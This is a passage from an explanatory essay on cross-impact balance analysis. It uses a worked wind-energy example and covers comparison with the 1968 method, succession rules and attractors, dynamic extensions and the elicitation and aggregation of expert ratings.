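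The mirror image of the second scenario, with Nancy and Max disagreeing and the other three agreeing, fails because Nancy follows Helen when Helen agrees but ignores her and follows Max when Helen disagrees. Helen's influence on Nancy is the only block in Weimer-Jehle's matrix without the symmetry of the wind example, and it is enough to rule out one of the two opposite scenarios.

Tom and Ray have the same opinion in both consistent scenarios, although neither directly influences the other. They are linked through Helen, who listens to Ray and whom Tom admires. Max's agreement tends to make them differ, since it encourages Tom to agree and Ray to disagree, but Tom gives Helen more weight. Two scenarios are too few to establish a statistical correlation, and the match is a result of the invented numbers. Still, the example shows how indirect influences can emerge from a table of direct ones,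 which users of cross-impact analysis had wanted since 1968. Similarly, in the consistent scenarios of the wind example, strong support always occurs with low prices, even though the entries between them are all zero.

Checking 243 scenarios by hand would be tedious, and most studies have far more. Weimer-Jehle notes that almost all published studies use ScenarioWizard, a free program made for CIB. Researchers at ZIRIUS, a research centre at the University of Stuttgart, maintain the program, according to ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*. It can test every combination. The Cascade Institute's model has ten descriptors with three to five states each, so it has between 59,049 and about 9.8 million combinations.

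### What changed from the 1968 method

Gordon and Hayward also started from judgements about pairs, but they did something very different with them.

| | Gordon and Hayward's method | Cross-impact balances |
|---|---|---|
| What experts describe | Events that happen or don't happen | Descriptors with two or more states |
| Initial probabilities | One for each event | None |
| Judgements about a pair | Mode, strength and likely order | A rating for each combination of states |
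| Calculation | Decides events one at a time and adjusts the probabilities of the rest | Adds up all the impacts in a complete scenario |
| Use of chance | About a thousand random runs | None |
| Main result | A revised probability for each event | A list of consistent scenarios |

The most obvious difference in the input is that cross-impact balances use no initial probabilities. An expert who thinks that wind farms usually go up slowly, whatever the price and the public mood, cannot enter this opinion directly. The analyst can work around this by adding a descriptor with only one state, such as "planning law stays as it is", which has the same impact in every scenario. It works much like the constant G in Turoff's equation. If the descriptor's impact is −1 on a fast build-out and +1 on a slow one, the margin of the scenario with cheap energy and strong support falls to 0.

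CIB also gives every state its own impacts, whereas an event that failed to occur had none in the 1968 program. In the wind matrix, a slow build-out has its own row. It raises prices and weakens support, while a fast build-out does the opposite.

The calculation has no order of events, so it doesn't need Gordon and Hayward's digit for likely and necessary predecessors. It also allows two factors to influence each other in opposite ways. For example, high prices promote wind farms, and wind farms hold down prices. The entries for computing and poor returns in Gordon's chemical-industry matrix have the same form. They contradicted each other when read as ordinary conditional probabilities, but in CIB they form a loop.

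Applying the 1968 rules to the wind example shows how much the output differs. Suppose that high prices, strong support and a fast build-out are three events, each with an initial probability of 0.50. A rating of 3 becomes a strength of 1, so ratings of 2 and 1 become two thirds and one third. Every impact acts for the whole period, and the program decides the events in random order. An exact calculation over all six orders gives these probabilities:

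| Scenario (price, support, build-out) | Probability with the 1968 rules | Consistent in CIB? |
|---|---|---|
| Low, strong, fast | 18.1% | **Yes** |
| High, strong, fast | 16.4% | No |
| Low, weak, slow | 12.5% | No |
| High, weak, slow | 11.5% | **Yes** |
| Low, weak, fast | 11.2% | No |
| High, weak, fast | 10.5% | No |
| Low, strong, slow | 10.4% | No |
| High, strong, slow | 9.4% | No |

The 1968 method doesn't rule out any scenario. Its most common scenario is consistent in CIB, but its second and third are not, and the other consistent scenario ranks fourth. The results differ partly because slow building has no impact under the 1968 rules, so it can't push prices up. The 1968 figures also depend on the three initial probabilities of 0.50, which CIB doesn't use.

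Gordon and Hayward's method would mainly produce revised probabilities for the individual events: 56 percent for a fast build-out, 54 percent for strong support and 48 percent for high prices. These figures show very little about which developments belong together. The CIB result does show this, but not whether the cheap-energy future was more likely than the expensive one. For this reason, *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* objects to using non-probabilistic versions of the method in risk assessment.

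Policy tests also work differently. Gordon and Hayward raised an event's initial probability and ran the program again. A CIB analyst can instead fix a descriptor's state, ignore that descriptor's own balance, and see which scenarios remain consistent. If a tax keeps energy prices high, two scenarios remain, one with strong support and a fast build-out and the other with weak support and a slow one, so the tax alone doesn't rule out a slow build-out. If a government can guarantee strong support, perhaps by giving local people a share of the profits, only the scenario with a fast build-out and low prices remains. This gives a planner choosing between the two policies a clearer answer than a shift of a few percentage points, but the answer depends entirely on the judgement that support matters more than price.

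Both methods can miss the joint effect of several developments because they add pairwise impacts, which was Oxenfeldt's objection to the original matrix. CIB can handle some of these cases because only the highest score counts. Suppose a fast underground train needs both cheap tunnelling and public money. An expert can rate the presence of each at +1 for the train and −1 for no train, and the absence of each at −2 and +2. With both present, the train scores +2 and no train scores −2, so CIB selects the train. With either one missing, the scores are −1 and +1, so it selects no train.

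More complicated combinations need extra descriptors. Two subsidy schemes might each work well alone but cancel each other out, and no set of ratings for just the two schemes can express this. Weimer-Jehle proves that a CIB matrix with enough auxiliary descriptors and states can reproduce any system with a finite number of states, so adding up pairs is not too limited in principle, as some have complained. But the analyst still has to know that the subsidies interfere with each other, and a questionnaire about pairs won't reveal it.

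CIB and the 1968 method also give different results for the future with high prices, strong support and a fast build-out. The older program can produce it because a fast build-out only makes high prices less likely, and has no effect on a price the program has already set. CIB rules it out because the new wind farms should bring the price down. Yet a real country could spend years in this situation, with energy still expensive and the turbines that will make it cheaper still being built.

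## Does the balance calculation describe change over time?

When CIB rejects a future with expensive energy and a fast build-out of wind farms, it is not predicting that prices will soon fall. The result can be misread that way, especially because CIB's *succession* procedure replaces a failing scenario with another one and so seems to show what would happen next.

### From one scenario to the next

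Succession is a procedure in which the analyst moves the failing descriptors of a scenario to their highest-scoring states, tests the new scenario, and repeats. Weimer-Jehle presents it as a way to search for consistent scenarios. He illustrates it with the five acquaintances, starting from the scenario that is inconsistent because Tom is indifferent and Nancy disagrees.

1. Tom and Nancy both change to agreeing.
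2. Max, who listens to Nancy and Tom, now agrees too.
3. Ray, who likes to oppose Max, changes to disagreeing.
4. Helen follows Ray.
5. Tom follows Helen.

Nobody has a reason to change again, so the scenario is consistent. Tom has gone from indifference to agreement to disagreement on the way.

Succession ends in an *attractor*, which is either a single consistent scenario or a repeating *cycle* of inconsistent scenarios. The *weight* of an attractor is the number of starting scenarios that lead to it, including its own members. Each starting scenario leads to only one attractor, so the weights add up to the total number of scenarios.

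Weimer-Jehle lists four rules for deciding what changes at each step:

- *Global*: every failing descriptor moves to its highest-scoring state. This is the usual rule.
- *Incremental*: every failing descriptor moves towards its highest-scoring state, but only as far as the neighbouring state. Someone who disagrees has to become indifferent before agreeing.
- *Local*: only the descriptor that fails by the largest margin changes, on the idea that the element under most pressure reacts first.
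- *Adiabatic*: the analyst lists the descriptors from fastest to slowest, and only the first failing one on the list changes.

All four rules lead to the same consistent scenarios, because none of them changes a scenario that is already consistent. But they can produce different cycles and weights.

### The wind example, step by step

The wind matrix is small enough to trace the path from every starting scenario. The table compares the global rule with the adiabatic rule, which is applied here in the order price, support, build-out. "Cheap" means the consistent scenario with low prices, strong support and a fast build-out, and "expensive" means its opposite.

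| Start (price, support, build-out) | Next scenario, global rule | End, global rule | End, adiabatic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, strong, fast | Low, strong, fast | Cheap | Cheap |
| High, strong, slow | High, weak, fast | Cycle | Expensive |
| High, weak, fast | Low, strong, slow | Cycle | Cheap |
| High, weak, slow | No change | Expensive | Expensive |
| Low, strong, fast | No change | Cheap | Cheap |
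| Low, strong, slow | High, weak, fast | Cycle | Expensive |
| Low, weak, fast | Low, strong, slow | Cycle | Cheap |
| Low, weak, slow | High, weak, slow | Expensive | Expensive |

Under the global rule, the two consistent scenarios have a weight of 2 each, and a two-step cycle has a weight of 4. The cycle alternates between a state where the public likes wind power but few wind farms are built and one where wind farms are built quickly but the public has turned against them. The mismatch persists because support and building each depend on the other's level one step earlier.

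The cycle disappears when only one descriptor can change at a time, and each consistent scenario then has a weight of 4. If build-out is last on the list, price and support both adjust to the pace of building before that pace can change, so the initial pace decides the outcome. If build-out is first, the weights stay the same, but the initial level of support decides the outcome. The start with high prices, weak support and a fast build-out then leads to expensive energy instead of cheap energy. To choose between the two lists, an analyst has to know whether public opinion changes faster than construction, which the matrix doesn't show.

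### When the price matters more

Raising the impact of price on the build-out from 1 to 2 makes both consistent scenarios marginal, because the build-out's states are tied in each. Under Weimer-Jehle's global rule, a tied descriptor keeps its current state. The two-step cycle disappears, and each scenario has a weight of 4. But if a program always broke ties by choosing the first state listed, here "fast", all eight starts would lead to cheap energy. The expensive scenario would still pass the consistency test, but succession would move away from it.

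With an impact of 3, when no scenario is consistent, all eight starts end in the same four-step cycle under the global rule:

1. Energy is cheap, support is strong and wind farms go up quickly.
2. Low prices put investors off, so building slows.
3. With little being built, prices rise and support weakens.
4. High prices bring investors back, and building speeds up, which lowers prices and restores support.

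This cycle closely resembles the boom and bust of a real industry, but its length and what changes first depend on the rule used. It has six steps under both the adiabatic and local rules, but prices rise before support weakens under the adiabatic rule and after it weakens under the local rule. The system never settles under any of the rules. If the cycle described real events, a reader would most want to know how many steps it takes and what changes first.

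### What Weimer-Jehle proved

Every matrix has at least one attractor. The number of scenarios is finite, so succession must eventually return to a scenario it has already visited, and from then on it repeats. The wind matrix has eight scenarios, so the first return takes at most eight steps. A matrix can still have no consistent scenario, as the version with an impact of 3 shows.

A *symmetric* matrix does guarantee one. In such a matrix, the impact of any state on another equals the impact of the second on the first. Support and build-out have this relationship in the wind example, with ratings of 2 in both directions. Considering only these two factors, strong support and a slow build-out each have an impact score of −2, for a total of −4. Changing either one to match the other raises both scores to +2 and the total to +4.

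Weimer-Jehle proves that this happens in general. In a symmetric matrix, if a descriptor fails by some margin and moves to its best state, the total impact score rises by twice that margin. The descriptor's own score rises by the margin, and because impacts are equal in both directions, the combined score of the other descriptors rises by the same amount. The total can't keep rising, so the scenario with the highest total must be consistent, and succession can't cycle.

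The part about cycles holds only when descriptors change one at a time. Under the global rule, support and build-out can swap places forever even though their ratings are symmetric, as they do in the two-step cycle.

High prices promote a fast build-out (+1), but a fast build-out hinders high prices (−1). Weimer-Jehle calls a matrix made up entirely of such pairs *antisymmetric* and proves that it has at most one consistent scenario with a positive margin, though usually it has none. The wind matrix therefore combines a loop that tends to settle with one that tends to cycle, and the rating for price determines which behaviour prevails. Most real matrices probably contain both kinds of loop, because experts judge each direction separately, so analysts can rarely rely on the guarantee for symmetric matrices.

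CIB can reproduce any finite system, a result Weimer-Jehle calls a "theorem of universality". The proof builds two logical operations out of impact ratings. NOT uses a matrix with two descriptors, in which each state of the first promotes the opposite state of the second. In AND, the absence of either condition outweighs the presence of the other, as with the underground train that needs both cheap tunnelling and public money. These two operations are enough to build any finite table of inputs and outputs, and a rule that assigns a successor to every scenario is such a table.

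The matrix may need auxiliary descriptors that don't represent anything in the real system and only carry intermediate results. These descriptors also add starting scenarios, so the weights in the larger matrix can't simply be copied from the original system.

The paper also calls CIB equivalent to a Turing machine, the mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. This claims too much, because the proof supports only "any finite system". A Turing machine has unlimited memory, so it can run forever without repeating itself, and no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary machine will eventually stop. A finite matrix has a fixed number of scenarios, so running succession until a scenario repeats will show whether it settles. AND and NOT are enough to build any finite logic circuit, but they don't provide the unlimited memory a Turing machine needs. The difference hardly matters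 for scenario studies, which are always finite.

### Is a step a period of time?

The cross-impact balance matrix records only the direction and strength of an impact, not its timing. The 1968 formula had no separate term for delay, but it did take account of the year in which an event occurred. Some of the succession rules still encourage people to read succession as change over time. Weimer-Jehle justifies the local rule by saying that strong forces speed up a reaction, and recommends the adiabatic rule for descriptors that react at very different speeds.

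*Pathways for socio-economic system transitions expressed as a Markov chain* (Schweizer, Jamieson-Lane and colleagues, 2023) tests how much the choice of rule matters in a matrix that experts had filled in for an earlier study. The matrix has three descriptors (population, income per person and education), each of which can be high, medium or low, which gives 27 scenarios.

| Attractor (population, income, education) | Weight, global rule | Weight, adiabatic rule |
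|---|---|---|
| Low, high, high | 15 | 17 |
| High, medium, medium | 3 | 4 |
| High, low, low | 1 | 6 |
| Cycle: high, low, medium and high, medium, low | 8 | – |

The three consistent scenarios are the same under both rules. The weight of the last one, a "demographic trap" of high population, poverty and little education, rises from 1 to 6. The cycle disappears, and Schweizer and colleagues conclude that it was an artefact of updating everything at once. The two-step cycle in the wind example seems to be the same kind of artefact, but the cycle that appears when price has an impact of 3 persists under one-at-a-time rules.

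They also say that none of these rules gives a realistic chronology. They think succession makes sense only for descriptors that can change back, such as economic growth or the party in power. A sequence can't be a history if a technical breakthrough has happened in one scenario but not in the next.

Fixed rules also make change look more certain than it is, so Schweizer and colleagues tried several rules that involve chance. Their "Boltzmann" rule allows one change per step. It gives each possible change a value of e^(βΔ), where Δ is the new state's impact score minus the current state's, and β controls how closely the process follows the matrix. Making no change has a value of 1. The probability of each option is its value divided by the sum of all the values.

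In the wind example, suppose prices are high, support is weak and the build-out is fast. Changing support would raise its score by 4, and changing either price or build-out would raise its score by 2. With β = 1, the values are 54.6 for support, 7.4 for price, 7.4 for build-out and 1 for no change, so support changes first with a probability of 78 percent. Doubling every rating in the matrix would not change which scenarios are consistent, but it would raise this probability to 96 percent. The probabilities therefore depend on a scale that has no fixed meaning in CIB and on a β that the analyst chooses.

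The results also depend on the choice of formula. With the Boltzmann rule and β = 1, the population matrix almost always ends up with low population, high income and high education. Another rule, based on the arctangent, penalises changes that go against the matrix much less, and most of the attractors become hard to identify. Schweizer and colleagues therefore call the results a mathematically aided thought experiment and advise against quoting the probabilities.

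They compared the paths with a review of demographic research and found broad agreement. Under the arctangent rule, for example, a society's escape from the trap is less certain if education improves without economic growth. The agreement is encouraging, but it's a weak test of whether succession describes history. The experts who rated the matrix presumably knew much of the same research, and the comparison drew on several rules whose paths were not all the same.

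Ross, Gershenzon and Kleefeld (2026), in *Beyond Consistent Scenarios*, object to inferring an order of events from succession. They argue that every descriptor gets the same length of time to respond, so the apparent order comes from the procedure rather than from the network of impacts. They also note that expert ratings cover the direction and rough strength of an impact, but not how quickly change spreads.

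Their alternative replaces succession steps with a calculation of how a push on one descriptor spreads to the others and fades. It starts from a consistent scenario and treats small departures from it as continuous quantities. The calculation gives the order in which descriptors respond and shows whether any of them overshoots before it settles. It also estimates the effort needed to move from one consistent scenario to another, which can differ from the effort of moving back.

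Ross and colleagues avoid the artificial steps but still have to make assumptions about speed. Their equations pull every descriptor back towards its starting state with the same force, so an energy price on its own would recover as quickly as a national grid. The analyst also has to shrink the ratings if they are too strong for disturbances to die out. In the wind example, each rating would have to be less than 58 percent of its original size. Ross and colleagues tried a range of scalings and found that the order of responses did not change, but over that range the slowest recovery can take from 2 to 100 units of model time.

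They acknowledge that a unit of model time does not correspond to any calendar period, and say that this is true of every CIB approach. They suggest asking the panel how long the fastest descriptor would take to respond. The answer would be another expert judgement, but it would at least be about time, and it would put a date on the first response.

### A matrix for each period

Other researchers have added time to the method by dividing the future into periods and running a balance calculation for each. In *How to deal with non-linear pathways towards energy futures* (2019), Vögele, Poganietz and Mayer objected that energy scenarios used in policy advice tend to extend trends in a straight line, although the main variables have changed abruptly in the past. They used a small CIB model to show how the method could represent such changes.

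In this approach, some descriptors have a threshold or follow a set pattern from one period to the next. The analyst finds the consistent scenarios for the first period and, if any of them crosses a threshold, builds a new matrix for the next period. For instance, once wind power passes a certain share of supply, a weak grid might hold back new wind farms much more than before. Repeating these steps produces a tree, in which each path from the root to a tip is a possible history.

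The approach lets the scenario reached in one period change the rules of the next. It also takes a lot of work. Zhao (2023) notes in *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* that nobody can tell which thresholds a scenario will cross until the calculation has run, so the experts may have to be consulted several times.

Zhao proposes collecting all the matrices at the start, one for each period, with the same descriptors and states in each. The analyst finds the consistent scenario with the highest weight in each period and links these scenarios in a chain. Zhao sees the four succession rules as styles of policy. The global rule is a radical programme that tackles every problem at once, while the local rule is a milder one that tackles them one by one. Since the rule affects the weights, policymakers have to choose a style first.

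The proposal is simpler, but it loses the connection between periods, so the calculation for 2040 doesn't depend on what happened in 2030. Zhao recognises that, as a result, the chain could jump between a very good and a very bad scenario, because a symmetrical system can give both the same weight. In the wind example, the two consistent scenarios have equal weights, so a chain could go from cheap energy to expensive energy and back without any cause. Under the global rule, the attractor with the highest weight is the cycle, which Zhao's method excludes.

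Zhao suggests solving this by multiplying the weights by scores for how desirable each scenario is, or by asking experts to vote. Either would produce a smoother chain, but the smoothness would come from the scores or the votes. Zhao did not apply the method to a real case.

### Temporary shocks

Planners often want to know whether a brief disturbance would have a lasting effect. In the wind example, the answer depends on assumptions about how fast each factor changes. Suppose the system is in its cheap-energy scenario and a scandal turns the public against wind power for one step. Under the adiabatic rule with build-out last, support recovers and the system returns to cheap energy. With build-out first, construction slows before support can recover, and energy becomes permanently expensive. Under the global rule, the system enters the two-step cycle.

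PyCIB, an open-source program by Andrew Ross, simulates disturbances of this sort over a series of dated periods. Ross and Ross (2026) applied it to Germany's energy transition from 2025 to 2050 in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*. A language model simulating a panel of experts filled in their matrix, which has 15 descriptors with three states each, giving about 14 million possible scenarios.

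Each rating comes with a confidence level from 1 to 5. In every run, the program draws a new value for each rating, close to the original if confidence is high and further away if it is low. It then applies succession in each period, starting from the scenario in which the previous period ended. *Structural shocks* change the ratings at random, while *dynamic shocks* change the impact scores and can persist from one period to the next. A run therefore gives a linked path, which Zhao's chain does not.

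Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, used the same matrix to compare different sources of variation, with 500 runs for each set-up and six periods at five-year intervals:

| Set-up | What varies |
|---|---|
| One-off disturbance | Structural shocks, 4.5 times as strong in 2030 |
| Alternative worlds | Three versions of the matrix, each with its own strength of structural shock |
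| Uncertain matrix | Ratings redrawn every period with growing uncertainty, plus both kinds of shock |
| Random disturbances only | One basic matrix, with both kinds of shock |

In the runs with a one-off disturbance, an average of 43 percent of periods ended in an inconsistent scenario. This figure depends heavily on a limit that Ross set, so it is weak evidence that the energy transition will spend nearly half its time out of balance. The program allows at most seven changes per period, one descriptor at a time. Without the limit, most periods would end in the same consistent scenario, with net-zero emissions, a strong grid and high investment. Ross introduced the limit so that the paths would differ and the imbalances would show. In effect, it assumes that German society can make at most seven changes in five years, a number that came from neither the experts nor any data.

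The share of runs on course for net zero also jumps in 2030 in every set-up. Ross attributes this to two features the set-ups share, a start with all descriptors in their middle states and a basic matrix that pulls strongly towards net zero. The date of the jump is therefore not a forecast.

With an uncertain matrix, 2.8 percent of runs (14 out of 500) ended with high emissions, compared with zero or nearly zero in the other set-ups. This is probably the most useful result, because it shows that a bad outcome that is nearly absent under the experts' central ratings can appear when those ratings are uncertain. But the percentage depends on how quickly the uncertainty grows. Ross and Ross multiplied the spread of the ratings by 1.5 by 2050, and Ross multiplied it by 6. Multiplying by 6 would give the least certain ratings on Ross and Ross's confidence scale a standard deviation of 9, although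 ratings can only range from −3 to +3. If such a rating started at 0, about three quarters of the draws would fall outside that range, and the program would set them to −3 or +3.

Ross acknowledges that the parameters are mostly conventional or illustrative. He also acknowledges that the three alternative worlds differ in both their matrices and the strength of their shocks, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. Ross describes dynamic CIB as "structured expert judgement stepped through time" and says it is inadmissible to present it as a quantitative analysis of how a real system adjusts.

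## How are the judgements for a balance matrix obtained, and how much depends on who gives them?

A balance calculation only does arithmetic on the ratings in the matrix, so the scenarios depend on whoever supplied the ratings. Weimer-Jehle lists among the method's limits that it studies "mental models of reality" instead of reality itself. Two groups of experts could get different scenarios from the same list of descriptors. Differences between experts range from those that can't affect the result to those that can change it completely.

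### The question and its size

In the standard question, an expert imagines knowing only one fact about the system. *Using cause-effect graphs to elicit expert knowledge for cross-impact balance analysis* (Stankov, Useche and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from urban health in which the expert knows only that car use is high. The expert considers only the direct influence of car use on physical activity and decides whether high car use is a hint that activity is low (a positive rating) or that it is not low (a negative rating).

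This is easier than estimating a conditional probability, because the expert doesn't have to work out what the whole network of influences would do. But the wording can be confusing. Saying that high car use "restricts" low physical activity is a double negative, and means that driving makes people more active. A tired expert can easily enter the right strength with the wrong sign, which is a worse mistake than being off by one point.

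Ten descriptors with three states each form 90 ordered pairs. Each pair needs a block of nine cells, one for every combination of states, so the matrix can have up to 810 cells. If the three numbers in each row of a block add up to zero, as Weimer-Jehle recommends, the third follows from the other two, which leaves 540 numbers to judge. Many blocks are also empty because one descriptor has no direct influence on the other. Weimer-Jehle puts the share of possible links that matter at about half on average, which would reduce the number of judgements to 270. At a minute each, they would take four and a half hours.

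Writing down a reason for each rating takes longer still, but without reasons nobody can check the matrix later. A useful reason describes a mechanism, such as "High prices raise the income of wind farms enough for banks to lend", instead of repeating the rating, as "High prices promote wind farms" does. Other experts can then dispute the mechanism and see whether the influence is direct.

### Interviews, workshops, questionnaires and literature

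ZIRIUS lists experts, stakeholders and published literature as sources of ratings. The Cascade Institute adds "experienced estimation", which presumably means analysts fill in some cells themselves.

In an interview, the analyst can explain the question, ask for reasons and notice when an expert has misunderstood. Interviewing several experts separately also keeps their disagreements visible. However, interviews take a lot of time, and the experts don't hear one another's arguments.

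A workshop lets experts correct one another and usually ends with a single matrix, but that matrix may reflect the most confident speaker more than the best evidence. Ross and Ross complain that dominant individuals or a majority can decide the outcome of such meetings, and that organisers rarely record dissent. Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, warn against both forced consensus and reliance on a single expert. They recommend Delphi or the IDEA protocol, in which experts answer privately, discuss their answers, and answer privately again.

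Online questionnaires avoid the pressure of a meeting but lose participants. Thompson, Olugbara and Singh (2026), in *Cross-Impact Analysis with Crowdsourcing for Constructing Consistent Scenarios*, recruited experts on renewable energy through a post on the social network X. Participants had to meet one of several criteria, such as five years' experience or a published article. In two weeks 31 people qualified, but only 14 finished, even though the matrix had just seven factors with two states each. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the survey took too much time and mental effort. If so, even more people would probably drop out with a matrix of ten descriptors with three states each. Those who finish may also differ from those who give up, perhaps by having stronger opinions.

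An analyst can take ratings from the literature without using anyone else's time, but published studies seldom measure what CIB needs. Thompson and colleagues began with 36 factors from published articles, which would have required 1,260 judgements about pairs. They filled the matrix with path coefficients, which are statistical estimates of how strongly one factor is linked to another after allowing for the rest. They took the largest coefficient when articles disagreed, so the matrix exaggerates the links that researchers have studied most often. An empty cell was ambiguous, because it could mean that none of the articles had reported on that pair. They used this matrix only to choose the seven most important factors. They still had to ask experts for the ratings, because the coefficients describe links between whole factors, whereas CIB needs the influence of one *state* on another.

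### Choosing a graph instead of a number

Stankov and colleagues tried to make the task easier by replacing the rating scale with pictures. Their study of Latin American cities had eleven factors, including car use, street safety, taxes on sugary drinks and chronic disease. Each could be low or high, which makes 110 pairs and 440 cells. An interviewer took each expert through the pairs in three steps:

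1. The interviewer asked whether the first factor directly influenced the second. If the expert said no, zeros went into the whole block. Experts who knew causal loop diagrams, in which arrows connect causes to effects, also had to consider whether they could draw a direct arrow between the two.
2. If the expert said yes, they chose the graph that best showed how the second factor changes with the first. Some graphs were straight lines and others were curves. A fixed table converted each graph into ratings from −2 to +2.
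3. The interviewer put the choice into words, for example that high levels of the first factor strongly promote low levels of the second. The expert could then choose a different graph.

One graph covers both states of the first factor, which would otherwise need two ratings. Stankov and colleagues also argue that graphs make it easier to notice uneven relationships. An expert who has rated high car use at +2 for low physical activity may automatically rate low car use at −2. But people who stop driving don't necessarily start exercising, so the second influence could be much weaker. These opposites can affect the results, because a matrix made up entirely of them produces mirror-image scenarios.

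Three researchers familiar with systems thinking tested the questionnaire, and three more people tested it after its translation into Spanish and Portuguese. Stankov and colleagues revised it after each round. These tests could reveal confusing instructions, but they couldn't show whether graphs produce better ratings. That would require giving some experts the standard question and others the graphs, for the same pairs, and comparing the matrices. Stankov and colleagues didn't do this, so the advantages they describe are plausible but untested.

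The graphs still depend on their designers, who decide which curve counts as a 2 and which as a 1, much as the designers of BASICS decided how far a rating should move a probability. The graphs also require states with a natural order, such as low to high car use, so they don't work for a factor like the party in power.

### Can ratings be added like quantities?

Because CIB adds the ratings, its results can depend on how far apart the points on the scale are. Suppose there is one strong reason to build wind farms quickly, rated +3, and three weak reasons against it, rated −1 each. The total is 0, so fast and slow building tie. If "strong" counted as 4, fast building would win, and if it counted as 2.5, slow building would win. All three scales rank weak below moderate and moderate below strong, so an expert's use of these words gives no reason to prefer one scale over another.

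The spacing matters less in small examples. Each of Weimer-Jehle's five acquaintances listens to at most two others, so the result depends only on which influence is stronger. Any scale that keeps the ratings in the same order gives the same two consistent scenarios. Real matrices are more sensitive to the spacing. If half the links among ten descriptors matter, each descriptor is influenced by four or five others on average, and the total of those influences can depend on the spacing.

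An analyst can test this without asking the experts anything more. Weimer-Jehle notes that CIB doesn't need whole numbers and works with anything that can sensibly be added and compared, including fuzzy numbers, which represent imprecise values. The analyst could run the same matrix with "strong" set to 2.5, 3 and 4, and keep the scenarios that pass in all three runs. Those scenarios wouldn't depend on which of these spacings was used, though the test wouldn't reveal which spacing the experts had in mind.

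### Which habits affect the result?

People also use rating scales differently. One expert gives a 3 to anything important, while another almost never goes above 1. Weimer-Jehle's proofs about adding to ratings and multiplying them belong to a set of four *invariance rules*, which describe changes to a matrix that don't alter its consistent scenarios. The table's first four rows give these rules, and the last two give changes that the rules don't cover.

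| What the expert does | Can it change the consistent scenarios? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the same number across one row of a block | No | All states of the target gain equally |
| Multiplies all the impacts on one target by the same positive number | No | All the target's scores grow in proportion |
| Multiplies the whole matrix by the same positive number | No | All scores grow in proportion |
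| Adds a number to one target state in every row of one source, and subtracts it in every row of another | No | Each scenario uses one row from each source, so the two changes cancel |
| Multiplies all the impacts of one source | Yes | That source gains influence over the others |
| Rates a single influence more strongly | Yes | It may now outweigh the influences against it |

The second rule suggests that when large studies divide the matrix among specialists, they should divide it by target, so that one person rates everything that influences, for example, the build-out of wind farms. That person's general tendency towards high or low numbers then can't change which scenarios are consistent. This protection is lost if specialists instead rate everything that their own subject influences. In the wind example, a specialist in energy prices who tripled every number they gave would leave no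 consistent scenario.

Weimer-Jehle says that the rules also preserve the attractors and their weights, but the second rule doesn't always do so under local succession, which changes the descriptor that fails by the largest margin. Suppose the wind system starts with high prices, weak support and a fast build-out. Support fails by the largest margin, so it changes first, and the system ends with cheap energy. If someone triples all the impacts on the price, the price fails by the largest margin and changes first, and the system ends with expensive energy. The consistent scenarios are the same in both cases.

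The fourth rule means that a constant push towards one state has the same effect whichever source the expert attributes it to. In the wind example, an expert who thinks that wind farms are usually built slowly can therefore add 1 to "slow" in every row instead of using an extra one-state descriptor. This addition is something like an implicit initial probability.

Adding up each column of the matrix is a quick way to check for imbalance. Weimer-Jehle lists unbalanced columns among the causes of a "monotonous portfolio", a set of overly similar scenarios. An unbalanced column isn't always a mistake, since most influences on a descriptor may really point the same way, but the expert should be able to explain the imbalance.

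### Do experts include indirect effects?

Whether an influence counts as direct depends on which other factors are on the list. Driving can contribute to chronic disease by keeping people inactive and by polluting the air. In the study of Latin American cities, physical activity was a separate factor, so an expert should have left out the first effect when rating the influence of car use on disease. Air pollution was not on the list, so the second effect counted as direct. Adding air pollution later would have changed the correct rating, because the second effect would then have been indirect too.

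Counting an effect twice can reverse a result. Suppose fuel costs raise energy prices at a strength of 3 and new wind farms lower them at a strength of 2, so prices stay high. An expert who knows that public support leads to more wind farms might also enter support as lowering prices, again at 2. The downward effects then total 4 against an upward effect of 3, and the result changes to low prices.

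There is little evidence on how often experts do this, but Thompson and colleagues' matrix gives some reason for concern. They asked how a state of one factor would "impact" a state of another, without using the word "direct". All 42 possible links received a nonzero rating, compared with Weimer-Jehle's average of about half. Indirect effects could explain the difference, but so could the choice of factors. Thompson and colleagues had selected the seven factors for their strong connections, and two of them, "awareness" and "perceived environmental awareness", overlap in meaning.

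In addition, every rating has high states promoting high states and low states promoting low ones. A future in which all seven factors are high, or all are low, is therefore bound to be consistent, however strong or weak the experts thought each influence was. These were the only two scenarios ScenarioWizard found, and Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that this may have been predictable.

The third scenario, a mixed one called the "base case", was obtained by accepting states that scored up to two points below the best alternative. Some tolerance makes sense when ratings are uncertain, but this scenario fails the ordinary consistency test for four of the seven factors, so the experts' ratings support it much less than the other two.

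### When experts disagree

When several experts fill in the same matrix, they produce several versions of it. Weimer-Jehle describes several ways to handle these, including another Delphi-style round of questions. An analyst can also add the versions into a *sum matrix*, or evaluate each one separately and look for scenarios that reach a quorum, meaning they are consistent in a required number of versions. Adding and averaging give the same scenarios, because the average is the sum divided by the number of experts, and under the third invariance rule this division doesn't change which scenarios are consistent.

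Averaging experts' ratings can help because random errors partly cancel. If four experts make independent errors of similar size, the typical error in their average is half that of one expert. But this assumes that no expert is consistently better than the others. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, call this the "Random Expert Hypothesis", and say that every method of combining experts that ignores their performance depends on it. An analyst can measure performance by asking questions with known answers, but there is no known answer for whether public support promotes wind farms at +2, so the ratings themselves can't be used to decide whose should count for more.

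Averaging is also a poor way to handle disagreements about how something works. Suppose one expert fills in the wind matrix as before, judging that a fast build-out strengthens public support at 2 because more people earn money from wind. A second expert agrees with everything else but thinks it weakens support at 2 because people dislike the turbines.

| Matrix | Effect of a fast build-out on strong support | Consistent scenarios |
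|---|---|---|
| First expert | +2 | Cheap energy with strong support and fast building; expensive energy with weak support and slow building |
| Second expert | −2 | None |
| Average | 0 | The same two as the first expert's |

In the average matrix, building wind farms has no effect on public opinion, which neither expert believes. The matrix gives the same scenarios as the first expert's, so the list no longer reflects the second expert's objection. The only sign of a problem is that the consistency margin falls from 2 to 0.

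Thompson and colleagues used the median instead, because a few extreme answers affect it less, but the median can hide a split panel just as well. If seven of their 14 experts had rated an influence at +2 and seven at −2, their rule would have given 0, or "no significant impact".

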